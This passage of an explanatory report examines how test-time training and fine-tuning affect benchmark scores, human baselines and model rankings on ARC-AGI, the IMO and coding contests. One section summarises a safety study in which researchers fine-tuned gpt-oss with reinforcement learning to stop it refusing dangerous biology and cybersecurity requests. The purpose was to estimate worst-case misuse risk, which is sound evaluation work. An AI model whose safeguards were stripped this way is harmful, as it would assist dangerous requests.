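where $D$ is the number of demonstration pairs, $V$ the number of altered versions of each puzzle (counting the original) and $P$ the number of times each one appears in training. For a puzzle with three pairs, VARC's usual test-time budget is 3 × 51 × 100 = 15,300 presentations, and TRM's is 3 × 1,001 × 100 = 300,300. TRM thus gets about 20 times as much test-time training.

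An October 2026 study tested two networks, VARC and TRM, with the same five pretraining budgets (one of them zero) and the same four test-time budgets, for 20 combinations per network. Raising the number of test-time presentations from the lower level to the higher one improved the score in every comparison, with a median gain of 6.13 points for VARC and 5.38 for TRM. The higher level took 11 to 15 times as much GPU time.

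Other ways of using more compute helped less reliably. Using 1,001 versions of each test puzzle instead of 51 helped TRM in nine of ten comparisons but VARC in only three. More pretraining presentations helped TRM in all eight comparisons and VARC in four.

With equal budgets, VARC scored higher in 14 of the 20 combinations and TRM in 6. TRM led in all four combinations with the largest pretraining budget and the most versions, and VARC led in all four without pretraining. The ranking therefore depends on which equal budget a tester picks. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck say they didn't set out to rank the networks, which also differ in size.

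They also left out the hundreds of thousands of extra examples from a puzzle generator that the original VARC trained on, and removed TRM's early access to the test puzzles. VARC's best score fell from the published 54.5% to 40.0%, and TRM's fell from 44.6% to 37.5%. The gap between the networks shrank from 9.9 points to 2.5, so most of the published gap may come from data and training setup. With single runs, the remaining 2.5 points, or ten puzzles, could be partly luck. The consistent gain from more test-time presentations is much more reliable evidence.

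The larger test-time budget would exceed the competition's time limit. It took 22 to 30 minutes per puzzle on an A100, while an entrant gets an average of 12 minutes on the slower L4. The smaller budget took one and a half to three minutes. A network that ranks first in a paper with a generous budget could therefore rank lower on the competition's hardware.

### Competition limits and leaderboards

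ARC Prize publishes scores under three sets of rules, and the rules treat training differently.

In the competition, programs run without internet access, so no entry can call a commercial model. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page, winners must also publish their code. One run covers all 240 hidden puzzles, so a program can read every demonstration before it answers the first puzzle. Entrants who adapt their models on the pooled demonstrations get no information that the others couldn't use. The final ranking is therefore a fair comparison of complete systems within a fixed hardware limit, whether or not their weights change.

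The verified leaderboard mainly covers commercial models. ARC Prize runs each one once on the semi-private set, with a cap of $10,000 per run. On ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a model receives a puzzle and returns a grid, with no tools and no memory of other puzzles. HRM scored 32% on the semi-private set in a run in which the network trained on every puzzle in the set. Ranking that score against a commercial model's therefore compares systems that had different information as well as different computing power.

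The community leaderboard is open to any approach that is general and reproducible. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* page, most scores are self-reported on public puzzles, while ARC Prize runs the tests on semi-private puzzles itself. The labels showing which puzzle set a score comes from aren't always reliable. For example, the page lists TRM's 7.8% as a result on the public training puzzles, but Nguyen and Trinh attribute it to the public evaluation puzzles.

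An open-source community entry can move to the verified leaderboard if it runs in under 12 hours, costs at most $10,000 and scores about as well on hidden puzzles as on public ones. ARC Prize accepts a difference of up to 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, where the public puzzles are easier, and up to 3 points on ARC-AGI-2. HRM's drop of 9 points would be just within the ARC-AGI-1 limit.

The cost policy limits what a system spends during the run, but not the compute used to train it beforehand. Test-time training therefore counts towards the cap and appears in the cost per task, while earlier domain fine-tuning doesn't. HRM's $1.48 per task includes its training, whereas the o3 run's cost left out whatever OpenAI had spent on tuning with ARC puzzles. A chart of score against cost therefore makes adapted systems look expensive relative to frozen models that had a lot of training beforehand.

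ARC Prize applies these limits with some flexibility. It accepted HRM's ARC-AGI-2 run although it took 12 hours and 35 minutes. The GPT-6 Astra runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost between $17,332 and $48,090 at the four highest effort settings, over the $10,000 cap.

Relying on single runs also limits what a ranking can show. Nguyen and Trinh found that scores from repeated runs of an identical NVARC system had a standard deviation of 1.94 points, so two such runs would differ by more than 5.4 points about one time in twenty. Scores close to 100% probably vary less, but the three commercial models at the top of ARC-AGI-2 are only 2 points apart, or two or three puzzles out of 120, so their order is weak evidence that one is better than another.

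### How ARC Prize labels memory on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize has already faced a similar problem with frozen models, whose ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on whether the harness preserves their reasoning between moves. When OpenAI published higher scores from its own software in July 2026, it argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standardised approach without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

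Both positions are reasonable, because a buyer wants to know what a model can do with the software its maker recommends, but a comparison between makers needs a common setup. The organisers now allow both setups, the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter harness, and report their scores separately. The choice of harness changes which model ranks first. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, at 81.2% against 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. On ARC Prize's results page, which gives one ARC-AGI-3 figure per model without naming the harness, GPT-6.2 leads with 100% against 97.72%.

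A label helps only if people report it with the score. After GPT-6 Astra's launch, many reports compared its 99.9% in OpenAI's own harness with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage had made this mistake. It also notes that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum effort.

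### What the labels leave open about weight updates

The existing labels answer several questions about an adapted entry, but none of them records whether the weights changed during the run.

| Label or rule | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-private or private set | The developer couldn't train on the answers in advance | Whether the system trained on the demonstrations of one puzzle or of all |
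| Cost per task | How much the whole run cost, including any training | How much preparation came before it |
| Kaggle system | The entry ran under the competition's compute limits | Whether it used the time for training or for reasoning |
| Standard or Provider Adapter harness | How the model carries text and reasoning from one move to the next | Whether changes to the weights also carry over |
| "Tuned", as used for o3 | The developer had trained the model on ARC puzzles | How much that helped, and whether unlabelled models had similar training |

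One example of the carry-over problem is Vision - Continual Learning v1, an ARC-AGI-3 entry on the community leaderboard that scored 63.1% on the public games at a cost of $4,788. It is described as using "continual-learning weights carried across games and levels", which could mean that the model keeps training as it plays, with no reset between games. Only the description indicates this, and the score column doesn't distinguish the entry from Retrodict, an agent that records what it has seen in each game and scored 99.9% for $654.

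Labeling an entry "frozen" or "adapted" wouldn't always be enough. Six hours into a nine-hour run, one of Frieder's ARC-AGI-3 submissions replaced the model's weights with ones trained by reinforcement learning before the run. The weights therefore changed during the test, although the model learned nothing from it. Nguyen and Trinh shrank Qwen3.8-Flash-Next by removing the parts it used least, relying partly on statistics from ARC training puzzles. This fitted the model to ARC, although the pruning itself involved no gradient steps.

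A more useful label would include whether the developer had prepared the model with ARC-like puzzles, what the model trained on during the run and when it reset, and the same system's score with the updates switched off. The first two would have made HRM's position clear from the start, since its published training data already listed the evaluation puzzles. In place of the third, HRM's label would have needed a note that the model can't run without the updates.

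## Human baselines when the model trains on each task

ARC Prize's leaderboard lists a "human panel" that scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 100% on ARC-AGI-2. Neither figure is an average person's score, and the two come from different kinds of test. Teams have claimed that their models, which train on each task, matched average people on ARC, beat expert programmers and reached a silver-medal score at a mathematics olympiad. Whether these comparisons are valid depends on who the people were and what conditions they worked under.

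### What a human baseline fixes

A human score means little unless the reader knows who took the test, how much time, practice and feedback they had, how many attempts they got, which tools they could use and what they earned. The ARC study by LeGris and colleagues reports all of these. For the harder of its two puzzle sets, it recruited 946 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They drew their answers in a simple grid editor, and a session took 29 minutes on average. Each worker earned $10 regardless of score, plus a $1 bonus if they solved and adequately explained one randomly chosen puzzle.

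Even this careful study leaves a wide margin of uncertainty in the human average, because 242 of the 946 workers left before finishing. The reported average with two attempts is 60.2%, but it would have been 52.4% if those workers had failed every remaining puzzle and 65.4% if they had solved every one.

Most baselines come with much less detail. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 of them and concluded that existing methods are too weak and too poorly documented to measure differences between people and models reliably. An audit in *HumanVQA* (2026) covered 101 reports on benchmarks for models that process images and text. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those gave a time limit. Without knowing the time limit, readers can't tell whether a model that trains for seven minutes on each task had more time than the people did.

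*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, and how the human test differed from the model's. Updating the model's weights during the test is clearly such a difference.

### Averages, panels and solvable puzzles

The 98% for ARC-AGI-1 is the score of one of the two people who tried the original private puzzles, and there is no reason to think either was typical. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that they scored 97% and 98% and solved every puzzle between them.

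The human panel's 100% on ARC-AGI-2 results from how the puzzles were selected and isn't any one person's score. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public, who worked alone at computers in a conference room for 90 minutes at a time. The organisers kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved it, or at least one of its test grids, within two attempts.

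A puzzle can pass this rule even if most people fail it. If each person has a chance $p$ of solving a puzzle and nine people try it, the chance that at least two succeed is

$$1 - (1-p)^9 - 9p(1-p)^8.$$

If nine people try a puzzle, the chance that at least two of them solve it is 98% when half of people can solve it, and still 26% when only one person in nine can. To get a comparable score for a model, testers would have to run it about nine times on each puzzle and count every puzzle that it solved at least twice. A model that solved each puzzle half the time would then score about 98%, although its ordinary score would be 50%.

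The average participant's score on ARC-AGI-2 is harder to determine. Chollet and colleagues give 62% for all attempts at candidate puzzles, including many puzzles they later dropped. For the puzzles they kept, they give 66% or 75%, depending on how they average. These two figures are probably too high, because they used the same attempts to choose which puzzles to keep. The figures also seem to include the easier training puzzles.

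The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimates that humans average at most 53% on the 120 semi-private puzzles. The estimate divides the number of people who solved each puzzle, about 4.8 according to a chart, by the number who tried it, 9 or 10 according to ARC Prize's announcement. This could be an underestimate, because the 13,405 recorded attempts at 1,848 test grids average only 7.3 per grid, and 4.8 successes in 7.3 attempts would be 66%.

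| Baseline | Score | Counterpart for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Average crowd worker, public ARC-AGI-1, two attempts | 60.2% | Average of many runs with two answers per puzzle |
| At least one of about ten crowd workers, same puzzles | 97.8% | At least one success in about ten runs |
| Better of two testers, private ARC-AGI-1 | 98% | Better of two runs |
| Average participant, semi-private ARC-AGI-2 | Roughly 48% to 66% | Average of many runs with two answers per puzzle |
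| At least two participants, ARC-AGI-2 | 100% | At least two successes in up to ten runs, on puzzles chosen by the same rule |

GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on the semi-private puzzles, far above the average participant's score but below the panel's, so people who use different baselines can disagree about whether it has reached human level.

The way participants were paid may have lowered the human averages on ARC-AGI-2. They got $115 to $150 per session and $5 for each solved puzzle. The forum post points out that participants could earn the most in 90 minutes by skipping hard puzzles. The median attempt took 2.3 minutes, so spending ten extra minutes on one puzzle meant missing about four other attempts, worth around $13 at the average success rate. This incentive to give up early doesn't apply to a model that trains on every puzzle for a fixed time.

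### Claims to match the average person

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the team's paper on Llama, describes its best score of 61.9% as matching average human performance. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) describes VARC's score of 60.4% the same way. Both teams allowed two attempts per puzzle, so the right human average for comparison is 60.2%.

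Both scores come from combined systems. The best single models scored 53.0% and 54.5%, about six or seven points below the human average of 60.2% but within the range that LeGris and colleagues calculated for dropouts. The combined scores are valid for whole systems, but the human average is for individuals. A group of people who voted on their answers would probably score higher than that average, since people who misread a puzzle are unlikely to all draw the same wrong grid.

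Other conditions differed too:

| Condition | Crowd workers | VARC |
|---|---|---|
| Practice beforehand | One tutorial puzzle | About 400,000 example pairs from 400 training puzzles |
| Practice on the puzzle itself | Studying the demonstrations | Training on altered copies of the demonstrations |
| Time | 6 minutes 39 seconds per attempt on average | About 70 seconds of training per puzzle on one GPU |
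| Between the two attempts | Told that the first answer was wrong | No feedback |
| Choice of answers | One person's judgement | A vote over 510 versions of the test grid |

The feedback helps people, because someone who learns that an answer is wrong can look at the puzzle again. In the few puzzles with several test grids, people also had to solve only the first, whereas Akyürek and colleagues required all of them. But VARC had far more practice than people did. It's hard to say whether these differences favour people or the models overall, so both models can fairly be described as about as accurate as the average crowd worker, but leads of 0.2 and 1.7 points don't show that they are more accurate.

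People vary a lot around the average, so a model that scores 60% doesn't necessarily perform like a typical participant. With three attempts, 33.8% of the workers solved every puzzle they tried and 16.7% solved none. Luck accounts for some of this spread, because each worker saw at most five puzzles.

### TTT-Discover against expert programmers

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compare TTT-Discover with the best entries in past programming contests. The table gives runtimes in microseconds for the kernels, where lower is better, and points for the two AtCoder contests, where higher is better.

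| Contest problem | Best human | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|
| TriMul kernel, H100 chip | 1,371 | 1,161 |
| TriMul kernel, A100 chip | 4,531 | 2,198 |
| TriMul kernel, B200 chip | 1,039 | 914 |
| TriMul kernel, MI300X chip | 2,516 | 1,556 |
| MLA-Decode kernel, MI300X chip, first of three machines | 1,654 | 1,669 |
| AtCoder fishing-net problem | 566,997 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder production-planning problem | 847,674,723 | 848,414,228 |

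The TriMul result is the most convincing. The adapted model's kernel was the fastest on all four chips, although the model had trained only on H100 timings. The organisers of the kernel contest reviewed the solution and found that it used a similar strategy to the best human entries but executed it better. They also warned that its lower-precision arithmetic, which the rules allowed, could cause numerical problems in full workloads.

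The adapted model's lead over the best human depends on who entered, because the best result in a small group can change a lot when one person joins or leaves. The second-best human kernel on the H100 took 2,368 microseconds, so without the top contestant, the adapted model's kernel would have been twice as fast as the best human one instead of 18% faster. The frozen model's best of 25,600 samples would have finished below fifth place.

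On MLA-Decode, the adapted model's kernel was slightly slower than the best human kernel on all three machines, but the differences were within measurement error. Yuksekgonul and colleagues do not claim that the adapted model beat the human kernel.

The fishing-net result is weaker evidence than first place suggests, because the margin was 65 points, or about 0.01%, and the run started from an AI-written program that would already have placed fifth. The contestants presumably started with just the problem statement. On the production-planning problem, TTT-Discover started from scratch and beat every human entry, but ALE-Agent, a system built on commercial models, had also beaten them all earlier, with 848,373,282 points.

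Yuksekgonul and colleagues used a program to score all 25,600 of TTT-Discover's attempts at each problem on practice test cases, which they made with a generator that AtCoder publishes. A contestant could score drafts the same way, so the practical limit for people is time. Someone who tested a new version every five minutes would test 48 in four hours and would need more than a year of full-time work to test 25,600.

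A TTT-Discover run costs about $500, which would pay for an afternoon of a programmer's time (five hours at $100 an hour). For about the same money, the run gets hundreds of times more scored attempts than a person could use in that afternoon.

### AlphaProof at the Mathematical Olympiad

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, took far longer than the contestants it was compared with. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its attempt at the five non-geometry problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

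1. Experts translated each problem into Lean by hand.
2. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, the language model Gemini proposed 500 candidates. AlphaProof disproved many of the wrong ones with short searches, including 99% on the first problem but only 7% on the sixth.
3. Gemini wrote variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. The most promising variants served as starting points for more, up to 15 times over, which produced hundreds of thousands for each problem.
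4. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove the variants and the original problem. Lean checked the results, and the program trained AlphaProof's network on the successful proofs.
5. Work on a problem stopped once AlphaProof had proved the original statement.

It solved three problems, including one that only five contestants solved, after two to three days of this training on each. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

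The obvious objection to comparing the systems with human contestants is that the systems had more time. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) acknowledges that the contestants had two sessions of 4.5 hours for all six problems, and an expert reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain notes that the systems took much longer than a human participant could have. Hubert and colleagues concede this, but reply that earlier AI systems could typically solve only a small fraction of the easiest IMO problems.

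The reply is good if the question is whether a machine could solve such problems at all. It doesn't justify treating the score as a silver medal, because nobody knows how many points the contestants would have scored with three days per problem, though some silver medallists would surely have done better.

Another objection is that experts translated the problems. The two independent judges, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, had told the team that they cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal problems, not whether it could translate them. Hubert and colleagues add that contestants can also get problems in their own language. The experts' help probably mattered little for the score, because an automatic translator also successfully translated the three problems AlphaProof solved.

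The number of chips also matters. On 258 past IMO problems, AlphaProof solved 43.7% with its weights fixed, using an average of 12 hours on one TPU (a Google AI chip) per problem. It solved 58.3% after training on variants of each problem for 500 TPU-days per problem. To finish in the 90 minutes that a contestant has per problem, Google would need 8,000 chips working perfectly in parallel with the training, but only eight with the weights fixed.

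Since the adapted run used 1,000 times as much compute as the frozen one, not all of the 14.6-point gain is due to weight updates. Increasing the frozen search from 2 minutes to 12 hours, a factor of 360, added 10.5 points. At the same gain per doubling, another factor of 1,000 would have added about 12. Frozen search may well level off sooner, but this extrapolation suggests that the adapted run's advantage over a frozen search with the same compute could be small.

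The time objection didn't apply to the leading AI result a year later. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that an experimental OpenAI model worked on the 2025 problems in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access. According to a statement from OpenAI quoted in *google and openai get 2025 imo gold*, the model read the official problems, wrote its proofs in ordinary language and reached gold-medal level. Its weights were presumably fixed while it worked. Its result is much easier to compare with the students' scores than AlphaProof's result is, although the model could have used far more computation in those nine hours than a person can.

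### What would be the same for a person?

Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that people learn without any boundary between training and testing. Someone commuting to work is trying to get there that morning, but is also gaining experience for later commutes. By this argument, a frozen model is the exception, because it can't learn during a test as every human test-taker does. Hubert and colleagues similarly compare AlphaProof's training on variants to a technique that the mathematician George Pólya recommended to students, solving an easier related problem first.

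This is a good reason to allow weight updates, but it doesn't justify ignoring how much training they involve. A human baseline includes whatever people learn during the test, in the time they have. An IMO contestant can try a few simpler cases of a problem, but not hundreds of thousands. A frozen model can also learn during the test, from examples in its prompt.

The commuting example also fits a model that keeps learning from task to task better than one that is reset after each task, because commuters keep what they have learned. Participants in the ARC-AGI-2 sessions couldn't be reset either. They tried about 33 test grids each, so practice on the early ones may have helped with the later ones. Their average is therefore more like the score of a model that keeps learning. For a closer match to a model with resets, researchers could score only the first puzzle each person tried.

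Different kinds of adaptation have different human counterparts.

| What the model does | Nearest human counterpart | Matching human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on one task's examples, then resets | Working through variations of a problem before answering | People on their first task, with practice variations and time to use them |
| Trains on similar material before the test | Coaching | People who have practised on the same material |
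| Trains on all the test questions without answers | Seeing the exam paper in advance | People who have had the questions beforehand |
| Trains on scores for its own attempts | Retaking the test after seeing the marks | People's scores after the same number of marked attempts |

People usually do somewhat better when they retake an ability test, and they tend to improve more if they are coached or see the same questions again. A baseline from people new to a test will therefore underestimate what they could do with preparation. It is unclear how much this matters for ARC. The two testers who scored 97% and 98% did far better than the average crowd worker. Easier puzzles can't explain the gap, because the two testers took the private puzzles, which Chollet and colleagues consider harder than the public ones given to crowd workers. Practice could partly explain it, but so could ability or motivation.

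The nearest thing to a retest is the study by LeGris and colleagues, which allowed participants three attempts at each puzzle. Participants solved about 24% of the puzzles on the second attempt that they had got wrong on the first, and about 10% of those still unsolved on the third. The lower rate on the third attempt might mean that being told "wrong" teaches people little about a puzzle, but the puzzles that remain after each attempt are also harder, and the people still working on them may be weaker solvers. The figures therefore can't separate learning from difficulty.

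A better test would randomly assign people to practise on ARC's training puzzles, practise on variations of the test puzzle, or not practise at all, and then give everyone the same time limit and number of attempts. The differences between the groups would show how much people gain from the kinds of preparation that adapted models get. The test would also show whether an adapted model that matches unpractised people can match practised ones.

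### Time, money, attempts or feedback

Testers can't match every condition at once, so they have to choose the ones that matter for the question they want to answer.

| Match | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Could the system do this by the same deadline as a person? | AlphaProof couldn't, with the hardware it used |
| Money | Which is the cheaper way to get a result of this quality? | A $500 run of TTT-Discover against a programmer's pay |
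| Attempts | Who is right more often with the same number of answers? | Two attempts per ARC puzzle |
| Feedback | Who learns more from the same information? | Moves in an unfamiliar game on ARC-AGI-3 |

The cost of human work on these tasks depends on whether one counts the fee for turning up. At the rates for the ARC-AGI-2 sessions, people earned about $8 for each test grid they tried, or about $13 for each one they solved. Most of that was the attendance fee, and each additional solved puzzle added only $5. The forum post on the human baseline cites a score of 52.9% for GPT-5.2, a frozen model, at $1.90 per puzzle, or about $3.60 per solved puzzle. The model was cheaper than people with or without the fee, but the difference is much larger with it. For an adapted model, the cost should also include training on the task and a share of any earlier fine-tuning.

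ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest example of matching by feedback, because people and models both learn how an unfamiliar game works from the result of each action. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) therefore measures efficiency by the number of actions a person or model takes the first time they play a game. According to *Schema* (2026), the penalty for using more actions than the human baseline is quadratic, so an agent that needs twice as many actions on a level gets about a quarter of the credit for it.

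Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions, and by the same logic gradient steps wouldn't either. A model could therefore train for hours between two moves without losing any points. This is reasonable for comparing how much models and people gain from the same experience, but a high score doesn't mean that the model learned as quickly or cheaply as a person.

Efficiency figures should also include failures. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), an agent finished 143 of the 183 public levels and, on those, typically used 0.77 times as many actions as the human baseline. This ratio leaves out the 40 levels the agent didn't finish, so it doesn't show that the agent was better than humans overall. The agent's overall score was 59.4%.

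## Comparing models when only some have been adapted

In August 2025, OpenAI compared a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it was about to publish, with frozen versions of rival models. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, so testing only the released version would have missed capabilities the model could gain that way. The comparison was reasonable for deciding whether to release the weights, but it would be misleading as a ranking of the models.

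### The gpt-oss fine-tuning study

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a skilled attacker who could spend a seven-figure sum on computing. They used reinforcement learning to stop the model refusing dangerous requests. They also used it for domain fine-tuning, which was meant to make the model as capable as possible in biology, with a web browser, or in cybersecurity, with a computer terminal.

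The team compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with four models that got no such training: OpenAI's closed model o3 and the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology, the team used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse. The table shows the results.

| Test | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge (unwritten laboratory know-how) | 1 point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
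| ProtocolQA (errors in laboratory protocols) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response (long answers about biological threats) | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench (experiments that went wrong) | Lower | Significantly higher |
| Four tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared |

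Scores on many of the biology tests rose a lot during training. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the browser and to the model no longer refusing. For example, the released model scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer. The cybersecurity training achieved little. The gain on the professional challenges was within the margin of error, and none of the other methods the team tried added more than four points.

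The team left out the fine-tuned model's scores on the high-school and college hacking challenges because the model had trained on them. That was the right decision, but it leaves only hard tests for judging the cybersecurity training. On one of these, a set of simulated networks, every model scored 0% without hints. The training might have helped with easier challenges the model hadn't seen, but these tests couldn't detect such an improvement.

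### What a win or a loss shows

Let $F_r$ be a rival's frozen score, $A_r$ the score it would get after equally thorough fine-tuning, and $A_g$ the adapted score of gpt-oss. An attacker can go back to the original weights if training makes a model worse, so $A_r$ should be at least as high as $F_r$. If the rival wins without any training, then

$$A_r \ge F_r > A_g,$$

and it would also win with training. If gpt-oss wins, all anyone knows is that $A_g > F_r$, and $A_r$ could be above or below $A_g$.

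Wallace and colleagues similarly argue that they are underestimating the worst case for the other open models and that most differences in setup favour gpt-oss, so a model that still beats it is probably more capable. That makes o3's lead on most of the internal tests good evidence that it is the stronger model. The main doubt is whether the fine-tuning got as much as possible out of gpt-oss. The team used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and a better-prepared attacker might get more out of it.

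The wins for gpt-oss are weaker evidence. Its one-point lead over o3 on Tacit Knowledge could come from familiarity, because its training data included a related dataset made with the same company as the test. Its lead over the open models on TroubleshootingBench is more convincing, since the original gpt-oss also beat them there.

The bias favored caution in OpenAI's decision about whether to release gpt-oss. OpenAI needed to know how much the model would add to what people could already do with open models, and fine-tuning those models too would probably have narrowed the gap between them and gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues, who had feedback from the evaluation group METR, concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

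One comparison in the study did give two models the same training. OpenAI had removed about half of the biology-related data from gpt-oss's pretraining and wanted to know whether this had weakened the model. The team trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model whose pretraining included that data, not to refuse. The two scored similarly on general and biology tests. Without this training, o4-mini's refusals could have made its biology scores too low for a fair comparison.

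### An invented example

Suppose three models take a test, and the testers later fine-tune all three on the same data.

| Model | Frozen score | Adapted score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 72 | 22 |
| Y | 64 | 70 | 6 |
| Z | 58 | 80 | 22 |

The maker of X publishes X's adapted score of 72 next to the frozen scores of Y and Z, so X seems to be 8 points ahead of Y and 14 ahead of Z. When all three models are adapted equally, Z moves from last place to first and leads X by 8 points.

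You couldn't have predicted this result from the frozen scores alone either, because Y has the best frozen score and the worst adapted one. Perhaps its developer had already trained it on similar questions, so it had less to gain from adaptation.

### Training every model on the same data

According to *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024), many real models are like Y. Developers may add question-and-answer text to the pretraining data, or choose the data mix that gives the best benchmark scores. This prepares some models for a test better than others, even though it doesn't leak test answers.

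Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models (models without chat training) on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They described each model's accuracy as

$$\text{accuracy} = r + \alpha \max(0, \log C - c) + \theta N,$$

plus random noise. Here $r$ is the score from guessing, $C$ is the pretraining compute, $c$ is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and $\alpha$ is how fast accuracy rises after that. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the lead of the newer models at equal compute. It came to about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

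The team then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each benchmark, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank and was no longer statistically significant. On GSM8K, a model's rank changed by 7.7 places on average and by as many as 21. On MMLU, it changed by 4.8 places on average and by as many as 16.

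To check the method, the team fine-tuned copies of the older models. The copies then outperformed the originals by a margin similar to the newer models' lead. Training both the copies and the originals on the task data removed this margin.

This doesn't settle whether the newer models' lead reflected real ability. On MMLU, it seems mostly not to have. When the team scored models by the probability they gave to the text of each answer, instead of asking them to pick a letter, the lead disappeared without any fine-tuning. The newer models were better at multiple-choice questions but didn't necessarily know more. This check doesn't apply to GSM8K, which has no answer options, and fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems may have taught the older models skills that the newer ones already had.

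Wang and Heckel (2026) used far less teaching in a later experiment, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. They trained each model on one problem with a known answer, then on the test questions with the model's own majority votes as labels, as in TTRL. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other teams had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. The fine-tuned versions led by 27 points on average in the scores those teams had published, but the gap almost vanished after all the models had the same training.

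One labelled problem can't teach much mathematics, so most of the ability that seemed to be missing was probably already in the base model. But the 27-point gap is between scores from different papers, and some of it may come from differences in how the teams ran the tests. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which had learned from a much stronger model's answers, also stayed ahead of the base models after equal training.

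Wang and Heckel checked whether this training had produced general learning by adapting models on 250 of the MATH-500 problems and testing them on the other 250. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same, which suggests that the learning was general.

### Do the new rankings make more sense?

Equal training changes rankings, but that alone doesn't make the new ones better. One way to judge them is to check whether different benchmarks now agree. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, did this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks, which took 1,464 fine-tuned models. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau:

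$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs of models ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked in opposite ways}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

The average was 0.52 for the models as released and 0.76 after fine-tuning. If ties are ignored, this means two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

This is good evidence that unequal preparation caused much of the disagreement. The improvement may be somewhat overstated, though, because the team dropped six benchmarks on which fine-tuning had odd effects, such as failing to help more than a fifth of the models. The models had at most 14 billion weights, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

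Equal training could also change what developers do. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a theoretical paper, treats a leaderboard as a game in which each developer can spend resources to raise its score. Under the usual rules, the game has no Nash equilibrium, so whatever the developers plan, at least one of them could gain by changing its own plan. If the organisers give every model the same tuning before the test, then under mild conditions the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the leaderboard ranks the models by their underlying quality. Extra preparation then brings little reward, because the organisers' tuning already provides most of its benefit.

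### Where equal training fails

The same data can suit some models better than others. If Y gains only 6 points, equal training corrects the comparison when the gain is small because Y had already been trained on similar tasks, but adds an error when the learning rate was wrong for Y. The scores look the same in both cases. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by trying three learning rates for each model and keeping the best result on separate validation questions. It makes sense to give models the same data and the same tuning effort, even if their final settings differ.

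Fine-tuning can also damage a model. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) examines how models can lose their explicit reasoning during fine-tuning, and measures this loss separately from answer accuracy. If only one of the compared models is a reasoning model, training them all on short answers could put it at a disadvantage. A simple precaution is to use each model's frozen score whenever it is higher than its adapted score.

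An adapted model's score also depends on the data used to adapt it. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections, and its score on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points. With their own method, the score varied by less than 1 point when they changed the single labelled problem. But that method gets its labels from majority votes, which don't suit tasks like programming, where two correct answers can look very different.

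That method can also fail completely if a model starts out too weak. Without the labelled example, a small Qwen model trained on its own votes for a medical diagnosis test ended up answering "appendicitis" in 99.93% of cases, so its score of 25.0% is almost no evidence of what it knew.

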